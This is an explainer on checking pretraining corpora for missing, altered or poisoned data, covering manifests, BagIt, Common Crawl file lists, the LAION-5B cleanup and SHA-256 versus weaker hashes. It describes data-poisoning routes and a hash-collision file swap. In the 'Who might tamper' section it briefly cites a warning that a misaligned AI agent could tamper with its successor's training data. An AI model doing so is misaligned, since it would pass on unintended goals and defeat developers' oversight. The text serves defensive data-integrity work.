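# Completeness and integrity checks for pretraining data

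## The path from web page to training run, and where data is lost or changed

Pretraining is the long first stage of building a large language model, in which an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters until the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) reasonably well across an enormous body of text. Most of that text comes from the public web and passes through crawlers, archives, downloads, filters and storage systems before it reaches the training machines. Along the way, files go missing, old copies are used in place of new ones, and occasionally someone tampers with the data.

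Two kinds of check help guard against lost or changed data. A completeness check compares the items present with an independent list of the items expected. An integrity check computes a short fingerprint of each item and compares it with one recorded earlier. Both are routine in software distribution, but they are awkward to apply to pretraining data, partly because the datasets are so large and partly because much of the processing deliberately discards data.

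### An example corpus

The calculations here use an invented corpus of 1 billion documents. Each document has about 1,000 tokens, so the corpus has 1 trillion tokens, and it takes up 5 terabytes. The developer splits it into 10,000 files, called shards, named shard-00000 to shard-09999. Each shard holds 100,000 documents and takes up 500 MB.

The shards come with a manifest, which lists the items the corpus should contain, usually with the size, record count and digest of each. A digest is the short, fixed-length output of a hash function. Changing a single byte of an item gives a different digest, so the digest identifies the item's exact content.

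### Step by step from the web to the loader

The path starts with a crawler, a program that fetches pages and follows the links on them. Some developers run their own, but many use data from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that publishes large crawls of the web. *CuraWeb* (2026), for instance, describes a corpus made from twelve years of Common Crawl snapshots.

At this point the site owner decides what the server sends, and whoever runs the crawler decides which pages to request and how much of each to keep. But outsiders can also place text on pages they don't own or operate by using comment sections, as Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. These outsiders have little control over what happens to the text afterwards. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), who studied tools that feed junk or falsehoods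 to AI crawlers in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, describe a similar division, in which the tool's operator controls what its own address serves and the corpus builder controls the rest.

Common Crawl saves server responses in WARC files, a standard archive format, and derives two lighter sets from them, WAT files with metadata and WET files with plain text. It also publishes an index of the captured pages. According to PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*, the organisation says it cannot edit WARC files after publication without breaking their integrity. Mistakes also stay in a fixed archive, and Common Crawl (2024) opened a public errata page to list them. One entry reports that WARC files from the August 2018 crawl have a stray empty line between the headers and the content of the page records. A digest computed from such a file will keep matching, so it won't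 reveal the error.

The developer then copies the data to its own machines, either as whole files or in pieces. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a report on a Turkish language model, describes looking up the Turkish records in the index of each monthly crawl and requesting only the byte ranges that contain them. This greatly reduces traffic, but a digest of the whole WARC file can't then be used to check what arrived, and a fault in the index silently leaves a gap in the corpus. Common Crawl's own list includes one such fault, in which the index for some crawls of early 2015 gives the fetch status of every page as −1, so a query for successfully fetched pages would return nothing.

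From here on, the developer runs every step and removes most of the text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this for an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots. Filters for spam, adult sites, very short or very long pages, repetitive text and languages other than English cut this to 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion documents, removing near-copies left 9.8 billion, and cutting repeated passages out of the remaining documents left 9.7 billion. In total, the institute deliberately removed about 96% of the documents.

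The paper reports 38.8 billion documents as the output of the filters and 38.7 billion as the input to deduplication. The difference is very likely due to rounding, but a real loss of 0.1 billion documents, a tenth of the example corpus, would produce the same published figures.

Other pipelines remove just as much. *CuraWeb*'s developers went from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion by removing only exact copies, which they identified by comparing SHA-256 hashes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a deduplication process whose designers accept some false positives at scale, so it removes some documents that aren't duplicates. A completeness check therefore needs a record of what each step removed and why, in addition to a comparison of the pipeline's input and output.

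A tokeniser next turns the text into numbers, one per token, and a program writes them out as shards. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026) describes this layout for a tiny Spanish cybersecurity model. Each training phase has its own directory of binary shards, and a sampler draws from the directories in proportions the developer sets. A large run does something similar with thousands of files, often stored on a cloud company's disks, so another party again handles the data.

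In the last step, software called the loader opens shards during training and passes their contents to the model. The data it reads can differ from the data in storage. Even Ettinger and colleagues, who publish their training data, describe the released mixes as reconstructions of what the runs sampled.

### Four questions that people run together

Calling a corpus "verified" can mean any of four things. Completeness means that nothing is missing. Integrity means that each item is unchanged since someone recorded its digest. Known provenance means that there is a record of where each item came from and what anyone did to it. Harmlessness means that training on the data won't make the model behave as an attacker wants.

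A corpus can be complete without being intact. If someone rewrites a single document in shard-02290, all 10,000 shards can still be present, each with the right size and the right number of documents.

Somebody can upload a corpus to a public hub with an invented account of its sources, and every digest will still match. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) make the same complaint about model cards in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, where they say that nothing stops publishers from lying in these descriptions of their own models.

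Known provenance doesn't make text harmless either. Zhang and colleagues traced the output of Poison Fountain, a web service that answers AI crawlers with text and code containing deliberate errors. They found 14 of its documents in Common Crawl's archives for the first half of 2026, and they checked the archived pages they analysed against the hashes that Common Crawl records. So the documents are intact, and their address of origin is known. They are also bait. (Whether so few would hurt a model is a separate matter, and Zhang and colleagues trained no models on them.)

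### Nine failures

The table gives one instance of each failure in the example corpus. Later sections test the checks against these.

| Failure | Instance | Arises by |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped shard | The download of shard-04217 fails and nobody restarts it | Either |
| Extra shard | A leftover test file, shard-10000, sits in the folder and the loader reads it | Either |
| Duplicated shard | A retry saves shard-00812 twice, under two names | Accident |
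| Truncated shard | The connection breaks after 310 MB of shard-06105 | Accident |
| Swapped document | Someone rewrites one document in shard-02290 and pads it to its old length | Attack |
| Outdated version under the same name | A mirror still serves last year's shard-07730 | Either |
| Document poisoned at its source | An attacker posts text on a public page before the crawl, and shard-03388 contains it from the first day | Attack |
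| Altered manifest | A script rebuilds the manifest from the damaged folder, so shard-04217 vanishes from the list as well | Either |
| Unlisted data | An engineer adds a folder of chat logs to the loader's settings the night before the run | Either |

The last column is approximate. Someone with write access could deliberately duplicate or truncate a shard, though a swap would probably achieve the same goal with less effort. Documents also change often for innocent reasons when a corpus is only a list of live web addresses, because site owners edit their pages.

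Common Crawl's *Missing WARC File* records that one WARC file and one WET file are missing from the June 2017 crawl. The matching WAT file exists, and the index still lists the pages that the lost WARC file held. A dropped file should be detectable in this way, through listed entries that have no matching data.

The crawler truncates pages that exceed a size limit, which Common Crawl's *Content is truncated* gives as 1 MiB before March 2025 and 5 MiB since. A field in the record is supposed to mark each cut, but Common Crawl's *No Truncation Indicator in WARC Records* reports that a crawler fault left some cuts unmarked. It suggests treating any content exactly 1,048,576 bytes (1 MiB) long as possibly truncated. This check doesn't detect cuts caused by a time limit or a network failure, because they have no characteristic length.

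A dataset listed by name alone, without a date or version, may be an old copy even if nothing went wrong. The Wikipedia text in Olmo 3 dates from March 2023, although the web text runs to the end of 2024. Ettinger and colleagues state both dates, but a manifest line that read only "Wikipedia" would not distinguish that copy from any later one.

Repetition can also be deliberate. The same developers repeat their best web text up to seven times. A duplicated shard is a failure because nobody planned it, but you can't tell from the files alone whether repetition was planned.

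Accurate counts of the same crawl can differ. On Common Crawl's mailing list, ht (2017), in *Pages versus URLs, and uniqueness of WAT file entries*, reported 2,534,229,771 entries in the WAT files of a 2014 crawl. The statistics for that crawl gave 2,641,371,316 pages and 1,718,646,762 addresses. Sebastian Nagel of Common Crawl explained that an address fetched twice counts as two pages, and that this crawl has more WARC files than WAT files. The gap of 107 million between pages and WAT entries therefore had an ordinary explanation, but it had to come from someone who knew the crawl.

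### Why the loss curve is a poor alarm

During training, developers watch the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts each next token, averaged over a batch of text. Missing data usually doesn't cause a visible spike in the loss, though a corrupted file full of gibberish may well cause one.

Suppose five of a corpus's 10,000 shards never arrive, and they hold 500 million tokens, or 0.05% of the corpus. The training loss is an average over only the text that the loader reads. If the developer shuffled the documents before splitting them into shards, the other 9,995 shards are statistically just like the whole, so the loss would barely change. With batches of 4 million tokens, the full corpus makes 250,000 training steps. The run would end 125 steps early or, if the number of steps was fixed in advance, repeat a little text. If the documents were not shuffled and the five shards held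 all the Turkish legal texts, the average loss might even fall, because some hard text is missing.

Poisoned documents are equally hard to detect from the training loss. If they make up a share *ε* of the tokens, and the loss on them exceeds the usual loss by *Δ*, they raise the average loss over the run by *εΔ*. With 1,000 poisoned documents among the billion, *ε* is one in a million. Even if *Δ* were 5 nats (the nat is the usual unit of loss), which would be a very large excess, the average would rise by only 0.000005 nats. One such document of 1,000 tokens would raise the average loss of its 4-million-token batch by about 0.001 nats, which ordinary variation between batches would easily hide.

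*Δ* can also be negative. Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, and found a median of 31 for Poison Fountain's text and 42 for FineWeb, a widely used web corpus. By this measure, Poison Fountain's text is more predictable than FineWeb's, with a loss about 0.3 nats per token lower.

Tampering with a model's weights is easier to spot than poisoned training data. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) note in *AI Integrity* that random noise in the weights makes the loss jump relative to saved checkpoints, whereas poisoned examples can bias a model's outputs without leaving an obvious sign.

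A behavioural test did expose one real omission. While evaluating Claude Opus 4, Anthropic found the model too willing to follow harmful system prompts (the standing instructions that come before a user's message). It investigated and found that it had mistakenly left out the only finetuning dataset containing such prompts, according to a passage quoted in *Notes on Claude 4 System Card*. The company said the problem was largely gone once it restored the data (Fortune, 2025). But finetuning is a later and much smaller stage than pretraining, and that dataset had a specific purpose that a test could check. It isn't clear what test would detect five missing shards of general web text, which have no such purpose.

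### Who might tamper

Banerjee and Aarne name four kinds of attacker: nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations. They rate nation-states the most likely and leave out profit-seeking criminals, for whom theft or ransomware pays better. These ratings are judgements, and there are few incidents to test them against. For completeness and integrity checks, an attacker's motive matters less than where on the path the attacker has write access.

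An outsider with only a browser can interfere only at the start of the path, by editing a public page, posting a comment or uploading code to a public repository, and must then hope the text gets through the filters. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray", and they expect terrorist groups to be limited to it because they have little money and modest skills. Such an attacker can't delete a shard or change the manifest, but the attack is cheap and is finished before anyone records a digest.

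An insider with write access to storage can cause almost any of the problems in the table. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite press reports from October 2024 that ByteDance had fired an intern for interfering with a training process. Banerjee and Aarne argue that executives deserve attention as well as engineers, because they can often override security controls. Nation-states can plant text in public, or gain access by breaking into the network, compromising a supplier or recruiting an employee.

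AI agents should count as insiders, since companies already use them to write code and an agent with write access to the data pipeline can change the same files as an employee with that access. *AI Integrity* warns that an agent with goals its developer never intended might tamper with its successor's training to pass those goals on. An agent without such goals could also do damage, for example by tidying a directory and then regenerating the manifest. A manifest kept in the same folder as the shards doesn't protect against tampering by people or agents, because anyone who can change a shard can also change its line in the manifest.

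## Listing what should be there and checking that all of it arrived

Any storage system can list what is on disk for a completeness check. The list of what should be there takes more care, because somebody has to decide what it includes and where to get it.

### What to write in the manifest

The manifest for the example corpus could have one line per shard or one line per document. At about 100 bytes a line, a shard manifest takes 1 MB and a document manifest takes 100 GB, which is 2% of the corpus size. The shard manifest is enough to detect a failed download. The document manifest is worth its size if people will later ask whether a particular page is in the corpus or demand that the developer delete it. A developer can keep both and open the large one only for such requests.

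A useful line in the shard manifest has these fields:

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Name | shard-06105 | Finding missing and extra shards |
| Size in bytes | 500,000,000 | Finding truncated shards |
| Number of documents | 100,000 | Finding documents lost in a conversion |
| Number of tokens | 100,000,000 | Planning the length of the run |
| Digest | A string of 64 characters | Finding changed content |
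| Source and date | Common Crawl, August 2026 | Telling a new copy from an old one |

The manifest as a whole also needs a version number and the name of the tokeniser used to count the tokens, since another tokeniser would split the same text into a different number of tokens.

Size and document count fail as checks in different situations. If the developer recompresses the corpus, every size changes, but every shard should still hold 100,000 documents. A page that the crawler cut off at its size limit still counts as one document, so counting documents won't detect that half of it is missing.

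### Where the expected list comes from

A manifest made from the destination folder after copying cannot reveal a dropped shard, because a shard that never reached the folder is also missing from the manifest. For example, if shard-04217 of 10,000 fails to download and an engineer then runs a script that lists the folder's contents, the manifest has 9,999 lines, the folder has 9,999 shards, and every later check passes.

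It is easy to make the expected list from the copied data by mistake, since the convenient tools work on folders. Filoma's *Dataset Integrity & Quality*, part of the manual for a Python library that checks datasets, shows how to make a snapshot of a directory with one command. By default the snapshot covers file names, sizes and modification times, and a slower mode hashes every file. An engineer who runs the command on the source before copying gets a good expected list, but running it on the destination afterwards produces a list that leaves out any files that failed to arrive. Even with a snapshot of the source, the default mode could raise false alarms, because many copying tools give each file a new modification time.

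The list of expected files should come from the publisher if someone else made the corpus. If the developer makes the shards, the program that writes them can add a line to the manifest as it closes each file. A manifest made this way protects against errors in copying the shards but not against errors in writing them. For example, if the program crashes just before writing the last shard, shard-09999, neither the shard nor its line will exist, and the remaining shards will run from 00000 to 09998 with no gap to show that one is missing.

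The developer also needs a record of what was planned, which for the example corpus can be just the number of shards, 10,000. Many tools put this number in every file name, as in "shard-04217-of-10000", so any surviving shard shows how many there should be.

### Comparing the lists

Call the set of expected names *E* and the set of names on disk *P*. The comparison goes as follows.

1. Look for repeated names in each list. This has to come first, because turning a list into a set discards the repeats. A name can occur twice on disk if the corpus is spread over several folders.
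2. Compute *E* − *P*, the names in *E* that are not in *P*. These shards are missing.
3. Compute *P* − *E*, the names in *P* that are not in *E*. These shards are extra.
4. For each name in both sets, compare the size on disk with the size in the manifest.
5. For each name in both sets, count the documents and compare the number with the manifest.

The checks up to and including file sizes need only a directory listing. The 10,000 names take up about 120 kilobytes of text, and a laptop can compare them in well under a second. Counting documents is slower because a program has to read all 5 TB, which takes about 83 minutes at 1 GB per second. Most developers would count them in the same pass that computes the digests.

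If four of the accidents from the earlier table hit the example corpus at once, the comparison gives this:

| Comparison | Result | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| *E* − *P* | shard-04217 | The download failed |
| *P* − *E* | shard-10000 | Somebody left a test file in the folder |
| *P* − *E* | shard-00812-copy | A retry saved the shard a second time |
| Size | shard-06105 has 310 MB instead of 500 MB | The connection broke |
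| Documents | shard-06105 has about 62,000 instead of 100,000 | The connection broke |

The comparison shows which files are missing or extra, but the engineer has to work out why. The output would be the same if an intruder had deleted shard-04217. Deleting extra files immediately is unwise, because they are sometimes new data that somebody forgot to add to the manifest.

### Why equal totals prove little

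The number of files on disk equals the number expected, minus the missing ones, plus the extra ones. In the table above, that is 10,000 − 1 + 2 = 10,001. If the expected and actual totals match, there are as many extra files as missing ones, but not necessarily zero of each.

If the only faults are the dropped shard-04217 and the duplicated shard-00812, the folder still has the planned 10,000 files, 5 TB, 1 billion documents and about 1 trillion tokens. But 100,000 documents are missing, and the model will train on another 100,000 twice. Comparing the file names reveals both faults, because the dropped shard's name is in *E* − *P* and the duplicate's name is in *P* − *E*.

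Real shards usually differ in size by at least a few bytes, so a byte-exact total would probably not match the expected total here. But people tend to round the totals they quote, and rounding can hide a difference much larger than one shard.

The error is harder to catch if the retry saves the second copy of shard-00812 under the name shard-04217, because the names then match too. If the two shards also have the same size and document count, only their digests will show that one is a copy of the other.

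### The arithmetic of spot checks

It is tempting to look for a random sample of the shards and skip the full comparison. If *m* of *N* shards are missing and an engineer looks for *n* of them, chosen at random without repeats, then

chance of finding at least one missing = 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items out of *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain none of the missing shards.

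If 5 of 10,000 shards are missing and an engineer checks for a random sample of 100, each missing shard has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all five are left out is about 0.99⁵, or 95.1%, so the spot check has only about a 4.9% chance of detecting any of the missing shards. To raise that to 95%, the engineer would have to check for 4,507 shards, nearly half the corpus, and even that sample would have less than a 2% chance of including all five.

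| Shards missing | Chance that a sample of 100 finds at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9,500 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 4,507 |
| 50 | 39.6% | about 580 |
| 500 | 99.4% | about 60 |

A full comparison of names finds all five and takes less than a second, so there is no reason to sample names. Sampling is more useful for slower checks, such as opening shards and counting their documents. If a conversion bug has damaged 5% of the shards, counting the documents in 60 shards chosen at random will very probably expose it.

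The sample has to come from the manifest. If an engineer instead picks 100 random files from the folder, all of them will exist, so the check can't detect missing files.

### "Complete" and "valid" in BagIt

Libraries and archives also have to move large collections without losing files, and many of them use BagIt, a set of rules for packing files into a folder (a "bag") together with a manifest. Users include the Library of Congress and many university libraries. Kunze, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *The BagIt File Packaging Format (V1.0)*, define two terms for the state of a bag. A bag is complete if it has the required parts, every file in the manifest is present, and every content file is in the manifest. In other words, *E* − *P* and *P* − *E* are both empty. A bag is valid if it is complete and the checksum of every listed file also matches. (Checksum is BagIt's word for what is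 called a digest here.)

In BagIt, a bag can be "complete" even if some of its files are truncated. Each line of a BagIt manifest holds a checksum and a path but no size. If the example corpus were a bag, the truncated shard-06105 would count as present, so the bag would be complete but not valid.

An optional field called Payload-Oxum partly fills this gap by giving the total number of bytes and the number of files. For the example corpus it would be 5000000000000.10000, and the truncated shard would lower the first number by 190 million. Kunze and colleagues intend the field as a quick way to detect an incomplete bag, and they require tools to verify all the checksums before declaring a bag valid. They are right to require this, because the folder with one shard dropped and another duplicated still has the correct Payload-Oxum.

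A large corpus might fill several bags. Every bag that arrives could be complete while another is missing, so BagIt has another optional field for entries such as "3 of 20", much like the shard names that include the total.

BagIt also lets a sender leave files out of a bag and list them in fetch.txt, which gives the address, length and destination of each file the receiver has to download. This suits big corpora because the sender can deliver the manifest first and leave the large files where they are. The length may be wrong or absent, and the specification advises tools to abort a download that exceeds the stated length. A completeness check will report each omitted file as missing until the receiver has downloaded it.

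The specification also describes a false alarm caused by accented characters. A computer can store the ú in "Núñez" as a single character or as a plain u followed by a combining accent. The two look identical on screen but consist of different bytes, and some file systems convert one form into the other. A file that is in the folder can then appear in *E* − *P*, while what looks like the same name appears in *P* − *E*. Converting both lists to the same form before comparing them prevents this. Names like shard-04217 have no accents, but differences in capitalization can still cause false mismatches. Some older file systems store every name in upper case, and a case-sensitive comparison would then report 10,000 missing shards and 10,000 extra ones.

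Kunze and colleagues say that manifests protect well against accidental corruption but are not designed to resist an active attacker. To defend against attackers, they recommend additional measures such as digital signatures.

### Common Crawl's file lists

Common Crawl publishes a list of the expected files with every crawl. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) gives 100,000 files of each type (WARC, WAT and WET) in 100 segments, with a compressed list of paths for each type. In the announcement of the November 2024 crawl, Common Crawl engineer Thom Vaughan explains that adding the server's address to the start of each line turns it into a download address. A developer can therefore use the same list to download the files and afterwards as *E*, provided they keep an untouched copy of it.

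The number of WARC files changes from crawl to crawl. Common Crawl's *January 2015 Crawl Archive Available* (2015) lists 25,139 files in 98 segments, and the November 2024 crawl had 90,000 files. If a download script had 90,000 hard-coded in 2024 and was never updated, it would fetch 90% of the August 2026 crawl and report no missing files.

The lists contain only paths, so a developer has to find sizes and record counts elsewhere. According to the announcement, the August 2026 WARC files total 84.78 TiB, or about 0.87 GiB per file. Because that total is rounded to two decimals, it can be off by about 5 GiB in either direction, which is the size of five or six average files. The page count of 2.14 billion is even less precise. It can be off by 5 million pages, which is about what 230 files contain at the crawl's average of about 21,400 pages per file.

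Common Crawl also publishes a downloadable table of the number of page captures in each crawl. These counts are better expected totals than the rounded figure. The table's counts of distinct addresses and distinct contents are statistical estimates, so a small discrepancy in them is not evidence of missing data.

A developer can find how many page records to expect in each WARC file by counting the file's rows in the index of captured pages. Dividing the total number of pages by the number of files doesn't give this number, because the segments of an archive have equal numbers of files but not necessarily of pages, according to *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl* (2024). Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models, keeps a copy of the April 2026 crawl, and its guide lists the columns of the index. Three of them give the WARC file that holds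 each page, the position where the page starts and its length.

The same columns can show whether a file has been truncated. Each page's start position plus its length gives the point where the page ends. If that point is past the end of the local file, the file is too short. This test doesn't require reading the file's contents, but it won't detect a cut that removes only material the index doesn't cover.

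Record counts matter because a download can be deliberately limited. NVIDIA's *Common Crawl*, a page in the manual for the company's data-preparation software, includes a sample program that downloads at most 10 WARC files and 1,000 records from each. A comment in the code marks the file limit as meant for testing. An engineer who copied the sample and left both limits in place would get at most 10,000 records out of billions, and would surely notice the shortfall. Removing only the file limit would leave a less obvious gap. At the scale of the August 2026 crawl, the output would cover every WARC file but only about 5% of the pages, and comparing file names alone would not reveal the missing records.

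### An index is not an inventory

The index is a reliable list of expected pages only where it matches the archive. The June 2017 mismatch described earlier was an accident in which the index still listed pages from a missing WARC file. A mismatch in the other direction became public in November 2025, when The Atlantic reported on Common Crawl's dealings with news publishers. According to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, the magazine's reporter, Alex Reisner, searched for the New York Times's domain in the crawls from 2013 through 2022. The public search tool returned "no captures" every time, although most of those crawls contain the newspaper's articles. Reisner found the same incorrect result for more than 1,000 other domains. At least one publisher told him it had used the tool and concluded that its pages were gone.

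Common Crawl's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) rejects the magazine's charge that the organisation lied to publishers, but agrees that its indices can omit pages its archive still holds. Common Crawl says that it responds to removal requests by making the affected addresses inaccessible through its public tools and indices, and that it leaves the published WARC files unchanged. It adds that a "no captures" result reflects how it generates the indices, not what it stores. The dispute continues, and Tobitt (2026) reports in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* that Digital Content Next, a trade body for publishers, has sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter.

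The effect of pages missing from the index on a completeness check depends on how the developer collects the data. If the developer downloads whole WARC files, the corpus will include those pages, and they will turn up in *P* − *E*. If the developer uses the index to choose which pages to request, they will be missing from both the expected list and the corpus, so the check will pass.

An empty search result also doesn't prove that a publisher's articles are gone from the archive. To find out, the publisher has to look in the WARC files.

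Common Crawl now publishes an opt-out registry with the full list from every legal request it has received. Developers can consult it when they find pages in the files that are missing from the index. The registry only records requests, so developers can't use it to tell which archived files still contain the text.

### Recording a deletion

A finished corpus can also shrink because its owner has to remove data, for example after a copyright claim, a privacy complaint or the discovery of illegal content. Unless someone records the deletion, it looks the same as accidental data loss.

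Suppose a court orders the developer of the example corpus to delete 1,200 documents, each in a different shard. All 10,000 shard names stay the same. In the new manifest, 8,800 lines are unchanged. Each of the other 1,200 lists 99,999 documents, a slightly smaller size and a new digest, and the total falls to 999,998,800 documents. Anyone who checks the cleaned corpus against the old manifest will find 1,200 shards each missing one document, which looks just like the result of a software bug.

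A removal record prevents this confusion. For each deletion, it should list which items were removed, from which version of the corpus, when, why and on whose authority. If *R* is the set of documents listed in the record and *E* is the old list, this time at the level of documents, then (*E* − *P*) − *R* contains the documents that are missing without an explanation, and the overlap of *P* and *R* contains the documents that should be gone but aren't. Both sets should be empty. The developer should also keep the old manifest, because without it nobody can later reconstruct what an earlier model trained on.

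The record needs some protection, because anyone who can write to it can disguise a loss or theft by adding a line to *R*.

The best-documented cleaning of this kind is that of LAION-5B, a list of more than 5 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. The non-profit LAION published it for training image models. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported, in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, that some of the links led to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION withdrew the dataset and compared its entries with lists of hashes from Stanford and two child-protection organisations. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B.

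LAION (2024) reports 1,129, 18 and 1,714 matches from the three sources, and 2,236 links removed. The matches add up to 2,861, so the sources must have overlapped. LAION also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported as possibly leading to private information about children. It then removed links that an automatic classifier had scored as likely unsafe, about 65 million for an edition called "research" and 176 million for a stricter one called "research-safe".

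An ordinary removal record would have been dangerous, because a list of the 2,236 links would be a directory of suspected abuse material. LAION therefore published only the new list. People who still have the old dataset can compute *P* − *E* and delete those links. The result contains tens of millions of links, nearly all of them harmless, so it doesn't single out the illegal ones. With this method, though, an outsider can't tell why any particular link was deleted.

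Every intact copy of the old LAION-5B correctly fails a comparison with the new list, because it still contains entries (*P* − *E*) that its holder should delete. Both editions of the new list are subsets of the original, so a full copy of the original contains everything in either one. If *E* − *P* isn't empty, the old copy has lost entries.

The published totals are harder to reconcile. LAION said its datasets had more than 5.85 billion entries before the cleaning, and it gives 5,526,641,167 for Re-LAION-5B without stating which edition it counted. The difference is at least 323 million. The removals for both editions add up to only 241 million, and that sum probably counts many links twice. More than 80 million entries therefore have no published explanation. The reason may well be harmless, such as a difference in what LAION counted, and nothing suggests that it lost data. But a reader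 who has only the totals can't rule out a loss, and a short table of removals by reason would have shown whether there was one.

### What still gets through

Comparing the lists doesn't check the files' contents, so shard-02290 passes despite its rewritten document. Last year's copy of shard-07730 has the right name, but its size is probably off by some number of bytes. An exact size comparison would then catch it, but only because the sizes happen to differ. If the manifest gives sizes in whole megabytes, the comparison would miss it.

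The poisoned text in shard-03388 was there before anyone wrote the manifest, so that shard passes as well.

Errors in the expected list are harder to notice because they produce no output, as with the manifest that a script rebuilt from the damaged folder. The engineer's chat logs are in a folder that the inventory doesn't cover, so they are in neither set, and the loader reads them anyway. The check also can't report that a web page is missing if the crawler never fetched it, because the list has no entry for that page.

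## Checking contents with cryptographic hashes

Comparing names, sizes and counts doesn't reveal the rewritten document in shard-02290, because the attacker padded it to its original length. To find it, a program has to read the shard and compare its contents with an earlier record. A second copy of all 5 TB could serve as that record, but it would be expensive and need its own protection. A hash function makes the record much smaller. SHA-256, the usual choice, turns an input of any length into 256 bits (32 bytes), normally written as 64 characters.

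### What a hash function guarantees

Possible shards far outnumber 256-bit digests, so some different shards must share a digest. A good hash function makes such pairs infeasible to find. Cryptographers distinguish two forms of this guarantee.

Second-preimage resistance means that, given a file *x*, nobody can feasibly find a different file *x′* with the same digest. This protects a file whose author is honest. A brute-force attacker would have to try about 2²⁵⁶ files.

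Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same digest. This is a stronger requirement because the attacker chooses both files. A set of *k* files contains about *k*²/2 pairs, so a match between 256-bit digests becomes likely after about 2¹²⁸ files. In general, this "birthday attack" on an *n*-bit digest takes about 2^(*n*/2) attempts. Nobody has proved that SHA-256 has either property, so confidence in it comes from many years of failed attacks.

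Accidental matches are not a practical concern. The example corpus has 1 billion documents, or about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, and the chance that at least one pair of different documents shares a SHA-256 digest is about 4 in 10⁶⁰. *CuraWeb*'s developers could therefore safely treat documents with equal hashes as identical.

### Why CRC, MD5 and SHA-1 fall short

Many archive formats and storage systems use a simpler checksum, the cyclic redundancy check (CRC). It treats a file as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed constant in arithmetic without carries, and keeps the remainder, which is often 32 bits long. A 32-bit CRC misses random damage about once in 4.3 billion cases, so it is good for detecting damage from failing disks and broken connections. But it is too short to identify documents, because among 1 billion documents, about 116 million pairs would share the same CRC by chance.

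A CRC offers no protection against an attacker. The remainder depends linearly on the input bits, so anyone who rewrites a document can calculate four bytes that restore the shard's original CRC.

MD5, a 1992 hash function with a 128-bit digest, was designed to resist attackers but no longer does. According to *md5sum*, GNU's manual page for a common MD5 tool, MD5 is more reliable than a CRC for detecting accidental corruption but is not secure against tampering. Turner and Chen (2011), in *MD5 and HMAC-MD5 Security Considerations*, write that the first paper with colliding MD5 inputs appeared in 2004, and they rule out MD5 for digital signatures. An IETF draft of the same document, *Updated Security Considerations for the MD5 Message-Digest and the HMAC-MD5 Algorithms*, still accepts MD5 when it is used only to detect errors.

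SHA-1 has a 160-bit digest, so a birthday attack should take about 2⁸⁰ attempts. Leurent and Peyrin, in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, cut this to about 2⁶¹, for roughly $11,000 in rented graphics processors. They also carried out a more dangerous attack, the chosen-prefix collision. The attacker chooses two different beginnings, with any meaningful content, and computes a block of bytes to add to each so that the two digests match. They estimate that this attack costs $45,000, although their own attempt cost $75,000 and used 900 processors for two months.

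Suppose an attacker prepares two versions of a dataset file, one harmless and one poisoned, with the same SHA-1 digest. The attacker uploads the harmless version, and the developer inspects it and records the digest. The attacker then replaces the file with the poisoned version, which passes every later check against that digest. Larger files don't require more computation to find a collision, because once the digests match, adding the same text to the end of both versions keeps the digests equal. The bytes computed to make the digests match look random and would stand out in plain text, but a compressed archive, an image or a binary shard can hide them.

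An insider who rewrites a document in a shard made by the developer's own software must match a digest that already exists. This requires a second preimage, which is harder to find than a collision, and GNU still describes finding a file with a given MD5 digest as infeasible. An old MD5 list therefore still has some value for checking a corpus that was made honestly. But a large corpus contains files from many strangers, who could have prepared colliding files, and there is little reason to rely on MD5's resistance to second preimages when SHA-256 is widely available.

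The US standards agency NIST wants SHA-1 phased out by the end of 2030 in favour of SHA-3 or the SHA-2 family, which includes SHA-256. In 2015 it had already told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 wherever they need collision resistance (NIST, 2022). The version-control system Git also uses SHA-1, as Leurent and Peyrin point out, so a Git commit identifier may be a weaker reference to a dataset than the dataset's SHA-256 digest.

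### The baseline

A digest becomes a useful reference once someone records it. A later match shows only that the bytes are the same as they were at that moment.

The download of shard-06105 lost its connection after 310 MB. If the publisher recorded the digest before the transfer, the check on arrival detects the truncation. If an engineer computes the first digest after the download, the truncated file becomes the reference and passes every later check. The poisoned text in shard-03388 was there before the developer could set any baseline, so checking the shard against that baseline can't detect it.

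Developers should therefore record digests as early as they can, and again after each step that deliberately changes the data.

A hash mismatch shows that the bytes differ, but the cause can be harmless. For example, a site owner may have resized an image that a dataset lists by its web address. Recompressing a shard can also change every byte of the file without changing the text. In *Sentry*, a paper on authenticating datasets and models, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) avoid this problem by hashing the raw data, which for an image means the decoded pixel values. A developer can keep two digests per shard, one of the compressed file for checking transfers and one of the text inside it, which stays valid after recompression.

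### Running the check, and what it skips

On Linux the usual tool is sha256sum. Given the 10,000 shards, it prints a line with the digest and name of each, and the engineer saves these lines as a list. With the option --check, it reads the list, hashes each file named there and compares the results with the saved digests. GNU's *cksum common options* documents this behavior, and Debian's manual page gives the same options for sha256sum.

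The command returns an error status if a digest doesn't match, if it can't open or read a listed file, or if the list has no valid line. A dropped shard therefore causes an error. But the command opens only the files on the list, so the leftover shard-10000 doesn't cause one.

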